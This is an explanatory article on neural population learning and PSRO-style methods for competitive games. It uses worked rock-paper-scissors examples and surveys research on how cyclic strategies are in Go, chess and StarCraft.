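# Neural population learning: training diverse strategy populations in competitive games

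## Why a single strategy is not enough in some games

Neural population learning is a machine learning technique that trains many game-playing strategies at once and stores them in one neural network. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) proposed it for competitive games such as poker and the video game StarCraft. It is one of a family of population methods, which train each new strategy against a collection of existing ones. A simpler method is self-play, in which a program improves by playing against current or recent copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs with superhuman skill at chess and Go, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes, but it can fail in games whose strategies beat one another in a cycle. A slightly altered version of rock-paper-scissors has this problem and is small enough to work through by hand.

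### A game with a circle in it

Suppose that rock beating scissors is worth 2 points, the other two wins are worth 1, and a tie is worth 0. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 |

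A policy, or strategy, is a rule for choosing an action based on what a player has observed. In rock-paper-scissors, players observe nothing before moving, so the simplest policies are "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". In StarCraft, a policy is a neural network that has to act on partial observations for a whole match, but the same definitions apply.

The best response to an opponent is the policy that scores highest against that opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. Dominance among the three is therefore cyclic, or intransitive. If it were transitive, scissors would beat rock, because scissors beat paper and paper beats rock.

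### What self-play does with it

Suppose a program plays a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock earns 2 against scissors and the other winning moves earn 1. It starts with "always rock" and trains against a copy of itself. In the first round it switches to paper, which beats rock. Its copy then plays paper too, so the program switches to scissors, and in the third round it switches back to rock. After 300 rounds it will have switched 300 times to a strategy that beats its previous one, and it will still be playing rock.

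Each of those improvements did work against the opponent at the time. But as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that a version that beats its predecessor should also beat all the versions before that. In this game, scissors beat the paper from one round earlier but lose 2 to the rock from two rounds earlier.

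Real learning algorithms shift their probabilities in small steps, but they can still fail to settle in the middle of the circle. Liu and colleagues ran self-play with a small neural network on ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where every win scores the same, and the policy kept cycling through the three strategies indefinitely. *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on agents for games with hidden information, describes a test of REINFORCE, a basic learning rule that makes moves with higher rewards more likely. The program began with an equal chance of each move, which is the ideal way to play the ordinary game, and drifted away in all ten runs. A larger bonus for randomness slowed the drift but did not stop it. When the program began by always playing rock and had only a small bonus, it kept playing rock.

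### The mixture that nobody can beat

A player can escape the cycle by being unpredictable. A mixture is a set of policies with a probability for each, and the player draws one at the start of every game. A Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is a pair of mixtures, one for each player, where neither player can gain by switching alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a game like this one has an equilibrium, which takes only a little algebra to find.

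Let r, p and s be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors in the equilibrium mixture. An opponent who faces this mixture earns, on average:

- 2s − p by playing rock
- r − s by playing paper
- p − 2r by playing scissors

If the mixture uses all three moves, all three amounts must equal zero. The game favours neither side, so an opponent who copies the mixture earns zero on average. If one move earned more than zero, the opponent would gain by switching to it, and the mixture would not be an equilibrium. No move can earn less than zero either, because the average would then be below zero. So p = 2s and r = s, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the equilibrium is rock 1/4, paper 1/2, scissors 1/4. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) study a family of weighted games of this kind in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*. Every game in the family has an equilibrium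 that uses every move, and with an odd number of moves there is only one.

Rock has the largest payoff for a win but gets only a quarter of the probability, because the probabilities must keep the opponent from gaining an advantage with any move. An opponent's rock wins 2 against scissors and loses 1 to paper, so the mixture needs twice as much paper as scissors.

An even mixture is the right answer in the ordinary game, but it fails here. Against it, rock ties, loses 1 and wins 2 equally often, for an average gain of (0 − 1 + 2)/3 = 1/3 a game. Rock, paper and scissors turn up equally often among the circling program's past versions, so a player who saved every version and drew one at random would still lose 1/3 a game to anyone who always played rock. The saved policies must also be played with the right probabilities. An older procedure called fictitious play finds these by responding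 to the average of all past play, whereas self-play responds only to the latest version. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove for their family of games that, when both players start alike, this average approaches an equilibrium, and the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

A single network could still be enough if it randomises its moves. Nobody can beat a policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The difficulty is training a network to reach that policy and stay there. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) accept that naive self-play can produce a maximally exploitable policy. But in five games where they could measure exploitability exactly, they found that population methods did not outperform well-tuned self-play with a term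 that discourages predictable play. The existence of cycles among strategies is therefore not enough to justify training a population, and the case for doing so depends on how well populations work in practice.

### When self-play is enough

In a purely transitive game, as Balduzzi and colleagues define it, every policy has a rating f, and the payoff is the difference between two ratings:

u(π, π′) = f(π) − f(π′)

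In a transitive game, one policy is the best response to every opponent, whatever the opponent's rating. Each version that beats the last must have a higher rating than every earlier version, so self-play keeps improving and never cycles. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) likewise report in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that plain self-play works in transitive games but can fall into cycles in others.

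Self-play has an advantage over training against a fixed opponent, because a copy of the program is always equally strong. In the Elo model used for chess ratings, the chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve as the rating difference changes, and the curve is almost flat when one side is much stronger. A program that already wins nearly every game therefore learns almost nothing from small changes in its play.

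Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where rock beating scissors pays 2 and every other win pays 1, the average payoff against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often is 1/3 for rock, 0 for paper and −1/3 for scissors. These averages serve as ratings, and the differences between them form the transitive part. Subtracting those differences from the payoff table leaves the cyclic part, which is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with every win paying 4/3. Rock has the highest rating, but the equilibrium plays paper most often. A ranking of single policies can therefore be a poor guide to what a player should do. How poor depends on the size of the cyclic part, which researchers have to measure for each game.

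### Measuring a mixture and measuring a population

Exploitability is the amount that a best-responding opponent can win against a mixture. In a symmetric game, where u(π, σ) is the payoff of policy π against mixture σ, the formula is short:

E(σ) = the maximum, over all policies π, of u(π, σ)

The equilibrium mixture has an exploitability of 0, the even mixture 1/3, "always rock" and "always paper" 1 each, and "always scissors" 2. When the two sides of a game differ, exploitability is usually defined as the average of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. Some papers use the sum instead, including *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of population methods by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024). The sum is twice the average, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

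Exploitability measures only a strategy's worst case. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) compares a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, though the first is clearly the better player.

A population needs a measure of its own, since the same policies can make a good mixture or a bad one. Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture over the population Π can reach. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, define it this way:

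PE(Π) = the minimum, over all mixtures σ of policies in Π, of E(σ)

If the population is {rock, paper} and the player chooses rock with probability q, an opponent earns q on average with paper and (1 − q) − 2q = 1 − 3q with scissors. Raising q increases the payoff for paper and lowers it for scissors, so the player does best where the two are equal, at q = 1/4, and loses 1/4 a game on average against the opponent's best reply. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table.

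| Population | Least exploitable mixture | Population exploitability | Outsider that beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| {rock} | rock | 1 | paper |
| {paper} | paper | 1 | scissors |
| {scissors} | scissors | 2 | rock |
| {rock, paper} | 1/4, 3/4 | 1/4 | scissors |
| {rock, scissors} | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | paper |
| {paper, scissors} | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | rock |
| {rock, paper, scissors} | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0 | none |

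In the table, adding a policy never raises population exploitability, which reaches zero only when the equilibrium becomes available. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that, in general, enlarging the set of mixtures never raises population exploitability, and that it is zero exactly when the mixtures include an equilibrium of the full game.

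Computing either measure requires a search over all possible policies. Relative population performance, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, needs only the two populations under comparison. Write down the payoff A of every policy i in population P against every policy j in population Q, and find the equilibrium of that smaller game, with probabilities p for the first population and q for the second. The payoff at that equilibrium is the measure:

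v(P, Q) = the sum, over all i and j, of p(i) × q(j) × A(i, j)

Let P be {rock, paper} and Q be {paper, scissors}, with rock scoring 2 against scissors. If P's player chooses rock with probability x, the player's expected payoff is −x against paper and 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1 against scissors. The lower of these payoffs is highest when they are equal, at x = 1/4, where both are −1/4. Q's player can hold the payoff to that level by choosing paper three times in four. So v = −1/4, meaning that when both sides play as well as they can, P's player loses a quarter of a point per game on average. As Liu and colleagues put it, a negative value means that some mixture in Q exploits every mixture in P.

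Under this measure, populations can beat each other in a cycle, just as single policies can. The population {paper, scissors} beats {rock, paper} by 1/4, and {rock, paper} beats {rock, scissors} by 1/2, yet {rock, scissors} beats {paper, scissors} by 1/2. A population that does well against one rival may therefore still lose to another. Comparing a population Π with the set of all policies removes this doubt, because in a symmetric game the payoff that this set can guarantee against Π is the population exploitability of Π.

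### Cycles inside and counters outside

A good population can contain cycles, and one without them can still lose. In the table above, the population {rock, paper, scissors} contains the whole cycle, and nothing beats its best mixture. In the population {rock, paper}, paper simply beats rock. A player who looked only at those two policies would call the game transitive, drop rock and always play paper, which loses 1 a game to scissors. Keeping rock in the mixture a quarter of the time cuts the loss to 1/4. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a policy that looks dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members have not yet been found.

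The test of a population is therefore whether any policy outside it beats its best mixture. In a symmetric game, only an outside policy can do this, because the equilibrium among the population's own members at least ties with each of them.

A population can score zero on population exploitability without covering the game. Balduzzi and colleagues imagine adding a move that always forces a tie. A population containing only that move has a population exploitability of zero, but it has none of the strategies that make the game interesting. Equilibrium play is also cautious. Against an opponent who always chooses scissors, the mixture of 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors earns 2/4 − 1/2 = 0, whereas rock earns 2. A player whose population includes rock can earn those points if they recognise the opponent. Some researchers therefore want populations to cover more of a game's cycles than avoiding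 exploitation requires.

### Why best responses in large games are approximate

In a game with three moves, anyone can read the best response off the payoff table. In a large game, researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains why this method fits: once the opponent's policy is fixed, finding a best response becomes a problem for a single learner. But the learner can stall on a policy that is good but not the best, and Liu and colleagues point out that there is no efficient way to tell such a plateau from a true best response. An exact calculation would have to go through every position in the game, and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points.

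Learned responses can come fairly close to a perfect best response. Timbers and colleagues trained neural-network attackers in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, two games small enough for exact calculation, and the attackers won between 86% and 97% of what a perfect best response would have won. An approximate best response wins at most as much as an exact one, so, as Bighashdel and colleagues note, it gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is. An attacker that wins therefore proves that the policy has a weakness, but one that fails doesn't rule weaknesses out, because a different attacker or more training might find one.

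## How cyclic real games are

Rock-paper-scissors is cyclic by design, but nobody can tell how cyclic chess, Go or StarCraft are from their rules. Researchers estimate this by recording how often each player in a set beats each of the others and looking for cycles in the results. Their estimates depend heavily on which players they include and how they define "transitive".

### Splitting a table of results

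The split into transitive and cyclic parts that Balduzzi and colleagues proved possible also works on real results, such as those of three Go programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined two variants of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and a rival program, Zen. One variant relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on a policy network, which proposes moves. The value variant won 70% of its games against the policy variant, the policy variant won all of its games against Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value variant.

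The first table shows each win rate as points above or below 50%, with the row averages as ratings.

| | against value variant | against policy variant | against Zen | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant | 0 | +20 | −10 | 3.3 |
| Policy variant | −20 | 0 | +50 | 10.0 |
| Zen | +10 | −50 | 0 | −13.3 |

Subtracting the rating differences from the results leaves the cyclic part.

| Pairing | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
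|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | +20 | −6.7 | +26.7 |
| Policy variant against Zen | +50 | +23.3 | +26.7 |
| Zen against value variant | +10 | −16.7 | +26.7 |

The last column is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which every win is worth 26.7 points. With more than three players, the cyclic part combines many such cycles. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the square of the whole. Here the squared results sum to 3,000, and the cyclic part accounts for 2,133 of that, or 71%. That figure is weak evidence about Go programs in general, because the 2018 study picked these three out of eight after earlier work had found a cycle among them.

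### What an Elo rating leaves out

The Elo model's S-shaped curve has this formula, where r is a player's rating:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i)) / 400))

A lead of 400 Elo points means ten wins for every loss. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proves that the ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. In rock-paper-scissors, each move does equally well overall, so all three get the same rating and the model predicts an even chance in every pairing, although paper always beats rock. The ratings reflect how many wins each player has but not which opponents the player beat, so they miss the cycle.

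For the Go programs, this loss of information reversed two of the three predictions. Elo ratings fitted to all eight programs gave the value variant a 41% chance against the policy variant, but it won 70% of their games. They gave it a 58% chance against Zen, but it won 40%. Adding two numbers per program to describe its cyclic tendencies changed the predictions to 72% and 46%. A model with more numbers to adjust usually fits better, so the improved fit alone doesn't prove that the extra numbers would help predict new games.

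Cycles also make Elo ratings depend on who plays whom. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever the true results don't fit the Elo model, at least two schedules of matches lead to different final ratings. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If A and C never meet, Elo puts A 147 points above B and B 147 points above C, so it predicts that A would beat C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. If A and B never meet instead, B has the highest rating and A the lowest, and if all three pairs play equally often, everyone ties. Copies of players also distort the ratings, since an agent's rating rises when more copies of an opponent it beats join the pool. These distortions are a problem for any training system that uses Elo ratings to decide which agents to keep.

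### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy playing share a common shape when their strategies are stacked by skill and the width of each level represents the number of cycles at that level. Under their hypothesis, the stack is narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow at the top. Few strategies are close to perfect, and few are so bad that they lose to everything. In between are many styles of similar strength, each with its own weaknesses.

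Go provably contains very long cycles. Go players could spend the opening placing stones in a pattern that encodes an identification number. Each player would then look up both numbers in a fixed table of winners, and the player listed as the loser would resign. Strategies like these can reproduce any table of wins and losses, including one in which all the strategies form a single cycle. Half a Go board can encode about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Even tic-tac-toe can encode 5.58 bits, enough to reproduce any table of 47 strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to play this way. A training program may never encounter these cycles either.

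"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested for the spinning-top shape in eight small board games (including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards) and the video game StarCraft II. For each board game, the researchers built 2,000 players from two standard search methods. They varied how far ahead the players looked, used 50 random seeds per setting so that players with the same search depth would play differently, and included players that searched for a way to lose. Each pair played twice, swapping who went first. Removing players with identical results left about 1,000 per game on average.

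They measured cycles in two ways:

- **Three-player cycles.** Write a table with a 1 wherever the row player beats the column player and a 0 elsewhere, and multiply the table by itself twice. Each diagonal entry of the product is the number of three-player cycles that include that player. The method doesn't extend to longer cycles, because it would also count routes that visit a player twice.
- **Nash clusters.** Find a Nash equilibrium of the whole table and put every strategy that it plays with positive probability into the first cluster. Remove those strategies, find an equilibrium of the rest, and repeat. A level of skill with many strategies that counter one another produces a large cluster, while a fully transitive game produces clusters of one.

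In the nine games, both measures were largest at middling skill. Two games from the game theory literature behaved differently. In Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of units among several fields, the clusters kept growing as the strategies got stronger, and Kuhn poker, a three-card game, showed a similar pattern. Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that such games may pose difficulties that matter little for the games people play.

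This shape affects how large a population needs to be. If a population contains a whole Nash cluster, any new strategy that beats every member must belong to a better cluster, so training makes progress. A population that covers only part of a cluster can cycle without improving. Simulations tested this by starting with the k weakest strategies and repeatedly replacing the oldest with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but once k passed a critical size, which differed from game to game, the process reached the best strategies in almost all the experiments. No size was enough in a purely cyclic game, while a population of one was enough in a game that followed the Elo model. Agents that begin by imitating skilled humans start higher up, where the shape is narrower, and should need smaller populations. However, nobody can compute the critical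 size for a large game without searching its whole tree of positions. The simulated learner also chose from a fixed list of strategies, whereas a real one has to discover each strategy by training.

How the researchers made their players also affects what the bulge means. A seeded player always makes the same move in the same position, so luck in individual games can't have produced the cycles. But a player whose search ran out of depth fell back on a random move fixed by its seed, and the winner between two such players is close to arbitrary. If the results among three players are arbitrary, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Some of the cycles in the middle may therefore come from accidental habits rather than recognisable styles of play. They could still trap a learner, but they are weak evidence about the strategic depth of the game. Czarnecki and colleagues also found a spinning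 top in an artificial game, where they drew each strategy's skill level from a bell curve and added random noise to each pairing. Most strategies were near average skill, where the noise was large enough to outweigh the differences in skill.

The StarCraft table instead covers 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, and the researchers warn that it describes AlphaStar's population more than the game. The earliest agents look as if they are trying to lose, because the system trained later agents to beat them and never trained the early ones to defend themselves.

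### Cycles in human chess

Search programs and people play differently, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human games. They collected over a billion records from two online chess servers, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month. They treated all the players in a band of Elo ratings as one strategy. Each entry in the table was the average result between two bands, with each band playing white and black equally.

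Nash clusters and three-way cycles both peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700, in every year from 2013 to 2020 and on both servers. Most players are also rated in that range. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck there because they have to learn to beat so many different counter-strategies. When they repeated the population simulation on the chess tables, it converged with populations of 50 or more, which matches the size of the largest clusters. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a program for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, reports the same pattern among human xiangqi players, with the largest clusters in the middle rating bands.

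These cycles are hard to interpret, however, because a rating band is not a style of play. The chess study counted one band as beating another whenever its average result was positive. In the Elo model, a ten-point lead adds only 1.4 percentage points to the expected score, so chance can easily put the lower band ahead over a few hundred games. A few such reversals are enough to create a cycle.

Another problem is that some rating bands had no games against each other. The researchers filled these gaps with the results that Elo predicts, which contain no cycles. Few people have very low or very high ratings, so the gaps are probably mostly at the two ends, which would make those ends look more transitive than they are. This would also make cycles appear to peak at the ratings with the most players.

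### Transitive but not additive

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Elo* that real games are mostly transitive and that the problem often lies in the rating model. They use "transitive" in its everyday sense, which concerns only who usually beats whom. A game can be transitive in this sense and still fail Balduzzi and colleagues' stricter condition, that results equal differences between ratings.

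In one example from the family of games that Bertrand and colleagues use, player 1 beats each of the other two players 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the best. But if every pair plays 100 games, player 2 wins 140 in total and player 1 only 110, so Elo ranks player 2 first. The split also ranks player 2 first, with ratings of 3.3 for player 1, 13.3 for player 2 and −16.7 for player 3, which leaves a cyclic part of 15 points in each pairing. By the measure that gave 71% for the Go programs, this game is 33% cyclic, although it contains no cycle.

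Their remedy is to give each player a strength s and a consistency c:

P(i beats j) = σ(c(i) × c(j) × (s(i) − s(j)))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. In the example, player 1 has the highest strength but is far less consistent than player 2. A pattern of results is cyclic if no set of positive consistencies fits it, and transitive otherwise. Bertrand and colleagues prove that any table is a sum of cyclic patterns and at most one transitive pattern, and they call a game transitive if its largest pattern is transitive.

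They tested the model by hiding 20% of the entries in each of Czarnecki and colleagues' tables and predicting them from the rest. This helps guard against false cycles, because a model that has only fitted noise will predict the hidden entries badly. On two tables of random numbers, models with more parameters did worse, as expected. On average across all the tables, the new model predicted better than Elo, and its advantage was greatest in cyclic games such as Blotto and Kuhn poker.

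They then analyzed human play, using 4.7 million Lichess games and 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games. The results depended heavily on how many games each pair of players had played. Chess looked fully transitive when they kept only pairs with more than 80 games against each other. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess even among pairs with more than 200 games, though the researchers still describe both games as transitive.

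That conclusion holds for a narrow group of players. Each game in the Lichess data had one player rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200, far above the band where Sanjaya and colleagues found the most cycles. If chess is shaped like a spinning top, cycles should be rare at these ratings, so the two studies are compatible. In StarCraft, where players choose one of three races with different units, the researchers pooled each player's games regardless of race, which could average away a cycle between races. A game whose largest pattern is transitive may also have smaller cyclic ones.

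### Newer measurements

*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025), a larger analysis of StarCraft II, seems at first to suggest the opposite. Its model, which doesn't assume any ranking of the players, predicted the winner of held-out StarCraft II games 76.6% of the time, against 71.3% for the standard model that underlies Elo. In professional tennis, it did slightly worse than the standard model (65.2% against 65.8%), so the gain in StarCraft probably reflects something about that game.

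The paper also reports that 70% of 1.25 billion triples of StarCraft players violate transitivity, but its condition for transitivity is strong. A triple fails if any player does at least as well against the stronger of the other two as against the weaker. The three-player example above, where player 1 wins 55% against both opponents, fails without containing a cycle. In a table of purely random win rates, 75% of triples would fail, and only a third of those would be cycles. The count also covers every possible triple among 1,958 players, whether or not they ever met, so many of the win rates are the model's estimates. The prediction test is good evidence that one rating per player is too few for StarCraft, but it doesn't show how much of what a single rating misses is cyclic.

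In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), 50 agents trained for a card game with hidden information and chance played a round robin with 500 games per pair. In 26 of the 190 pairs among the top 20, the agent with the lower Elo rating beat the higher-rated one, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded an even result. If all the agents were equally good, luck would produce only about five such reversals. Most of the reversals are therefore real, but each involves only two agents, and non-additive results can cause reversals even without cycles.

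Studies with few games per pair are much less reliable. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) reports cycles among language models that played one another at five board games, with each pairing decided by the best of three games. Luck can easily produce such cycles. Suppose that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 69% of the time, as Elo would predict. In a best-of-three match without draws, the weaker player wins 35% of the time in the first two pairings and 23% in the third. The three results form a cycle in 19% of tournaments, even though the true order is A, B, C. With 500 games per pair, such a false cycle would almost never appear.

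Statistical tests can check whether a table contains more cyclic structure than chance would produce. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed tests that detect this structure more reliably than the classical one, and found substantial, previously unnoticed intransitivity in real data. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) studies random tournaments in which players differ in quality, since a baseline of equal players is often unrealistic. Equal players produce the most accidental cycles, so using them as the baseline for players of mixed quality could cause real cycles to be mistaken for chance.

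### Players outside the table

If a cycle among sampled players holds up over many games, the game has a cycle, however the players were chosen. A table of results without cycles is weaker evidence that the game has none, because a missing strategy could complete one, as scissors would for a population of rock and paper. By Czarnecki and colleagues' count, tic-tac-toe has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, and their sample had at most 2,000. Bertrand and colleagues hid some entries in their tables, which tests predictions about new pairings of known players but not about new players.

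Training can also produce strategies that no human or search method in the sample would play. Bertrand and colleagues' method classed Go as transitive based on its table of search programs, but researchers have since trained attackers that beat superhuman Go programs.

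## How a population is grown and kept diverse

Go and StarCraft have too many strategies to list in advance, so a population has to start small and grow. Most methods repeatedly choose a mixture of the policies found so far, train a new policy against it, and add the new policy to the population. They differ mainly in how they choose the mixture, which affects how quickly the population completes a cycle.

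### Responding to the average

George Brown introduced fictitious play in 1951. In its population form, each new policy trains against all the saved policies equally often. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors, where rock beating scissors earns 2 points and any other win earns 1, and the population starts with one policy that always plays rock. The table shows what each move earns on average against the population.

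| Population so far | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rock | 0 | 1 | −2 | paper |
| 1 rock, 1 paper | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | paper |
| 1 rock, 2 papers | −2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | paper |
| 1 rock, 3 papers | −3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | paper or scissors |
| 1 rock, 4 papers | −4/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | scissors |

Paper is added to the population three times before scissors is, or four times if the tie goes to paper. After that, the runs get longer. If every tie goes to the move already being repeated, the next runs are four copies of scissors, eight of rock and twenty of paper. The population then has 37 members, and an opponent who always plays scissors still wins 6/37, or about 0.16, per game against the population's average strategy.

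Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that the average approaches an equilibrium in games like this one. In a large game, though, each entry would require a separate training run, and most runs would produce a policy already in the population. Fictitious play produces these repeats because it does not use the saved policies' results against one another.

### Responding to the equilibrium

The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed in 2003, does take account of this. An "oracle" here is a routine that returns a best response. The algorithm has four steps:

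1. Give each player a few strategies and write down the payoff of every pairing.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of that small table.
3. For each player, search the whole game for a best response to the opponent's half of the equilibrium.
4. Add the best responses to the table and return to step 2. Stop when neither player can do better than with the strategies already in the table.

When the algorithm stops, no strategy in the full game beats the small table's equilibrium, so that equilibrium also holds in the full game. The algorithm must eventually stop in a finite game because there are finitely many strategies to add. In the worst case it has to add every strategy, and even rock-paper-scissors needs all three. But there is evidence that in many games the equilibrium needs a smaller share of the strategies as matches get longer.

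### PSRO

Double oracle requires an exact search for a best response, which is infeasible in a game like StarCraft. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Marc Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind adapted the algorithm to such games by replacing the exact search with reinforcement learning. In their method, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), each row of the payoff table stands for a whole trained policy. Choosing a row means choosing which policy will play the entire match, and this game of choosing policies is called the meta-game. A rule called the meta-strategy solver uses the table to compute the mixture to train against, and PSRO allows any such rule.

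For a symmetric game, the loop looks like this:

```
population = {starting policy}
payoffs = table with one entry, 0

repeat:
    mixture = meta_strategy_solver(payoffs)
    new = untrained policy
    for many games:
        opponent = random member of population, using the mixture's probabilities
        new plays opponent and learns from the result
    if new does not beat mixture: stop
    add new to population
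    new plays every other member; record the average results in payoffs

return population, mixture
```

If the two sides of a game differ, each side has its own population. In large games the loop usually ends when the computing budget runs out.

Here is PSRO on the weighted game, starting from rock, with an equilibrium solver and exact best responses:

| Round | Population | Equilibrium of the payoff table | Best response | Its payoff |
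|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | paper | 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper, 1/4 scissors | nothing beats it | 0 |

PSRO needs two training runs to find an equilibrium that fictitious play is still approaching after 36. (A third run confirms that nothing beats it.)

The intermediate mixtures are weaker. In round 2 scissors is not yet in the table, so the solver drops rock and loses 1 a game to scissors. The population's best mixture would lose only 1/4. Starting from paper is worse, because the solver's mixture has an exploitability of 1 at first, 2 once scissors joins the population, and 0 only after rock does. Yao and colleagues therefore judge PSRO's progress by population exploitability, which cannot rise as the population grows. A later variant, Anytime PSRO, trains against the population's least exploitable mixture.

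### Choosing the opponents

The same loop reproduces several older methods with different solvers. A solver that always picks the newest policy produces self-play, and one that assigns every policy the same probability produces fictitious play.

Lanctot and colleagues argued that a policy trained only against the equilibrium solver's choice of opponents may never encounter the situations that other opponents create. In round 2, for example, the new policy faces only paper, so it never has to deal with rock. Their compromise gives every policy in the population a minimum probability of being chosen as an opponent. This minimum is a number γ divided by the number of policies, so with γ = 0.4 and ten policies, each one plays at least 4% of the games. In Leduc poker, a six-card game, a γ of 0.4 gave the least exploitable results, while 0.1 won the most against fixed opponents.

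A program can also learn to choose the opponents. *Neural Auto-Curricula* (2021) describes a method that trains the solver, which makes this choice, with no built-in concept such as an equilibrium. The learned solver performed as well as solvers people had designed from game theory, and one trained on small games also worked on larger games with a similar structure. It is less clear how well it would do in a game with a different structure.

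### Two costs of separate networks

Liu and colleagues, who proposed NeuPL, point out that when researchers train each policy as a separate network, they have to stop before the policy reaches a best response. Since a plateau can look like a best response, they set the training schedule by hand. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) also notes that this training needs a great deal of data.

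If PSRO stops training a response too early, it may need another training run to learn the same strategy. Suppose that, in round 2 of the weighted game, the new policy should learn to play scissors, but training ends when it plays scissors 20% of the time and paper 80%. This policy beats rock by 0.4 and paper by 0.2, so the solver puts all its probability on it. The best response to it is scissors again, so PSRO has to use the next run to learn scissors.

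The other problem is that every new policy has to relearn basic skills. In a football game, each network would have to learn to run and control the ball before it could learn a new tactic. Its opponents would already play well, and a beginner that loses nearly every game learns little. Liu and colleagues argue that learning such skills from scratch becomes intractable after a few rounds.

### Using more hardware

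Lanctot and colleagues' Deep Cognitive Hierarchies method trains many policies at the same time. It fixes the number of policies in advance and arranges them in levels, each of which trains against a mixture of the levels below. But the lower levels keep changing, which can disrupt the training of all the levels above them. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) found in *Pipeline PSRO* that the method almost never reached an approximate equilibrium in random games unless they steadily reduced the size of the learning steps.

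Pipeline PSRO avoids this instability by separating policies that have finished training from those that are still learning. Suppose the finished population contains only rock, and three computers each train a policy:

- The lowest policy trains against rock and moves towards paper.
- The middle policy trains against the equilibrium of rock and the lowest policy. Once the lowest policy beats rock, the equilibrium consists of that policy alone, so the middle policy moves towards scissors.
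- The top policy trains against the equilibrium of all the policies below it.

When the lowest policy stops improving, it joins the finished population and never changes again. The middle policy becomes the lowest, and a new policy starts at the top. Because the lowest policy always trains against a fixed population, the method keeps PSRO's guarantee of reaching an equilibrium when best responses are exact. The other policies start training early, though some of that training is against opponents that later change.

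In Leduc poker, with three computers, Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as the simplest parallel version of PSRO, in which every computer trains against the same mixture. McAleer and colleagues also tested Pipeline PSRO on Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and about 10⁵⁰ possible lines of play. After 820,000 games of training, it won an average of 71% of its games against four existing programs, and at least 65% against each. These opponents were weak, since earlier Barrage Stratego programs couldn't beat even intermediate human players.

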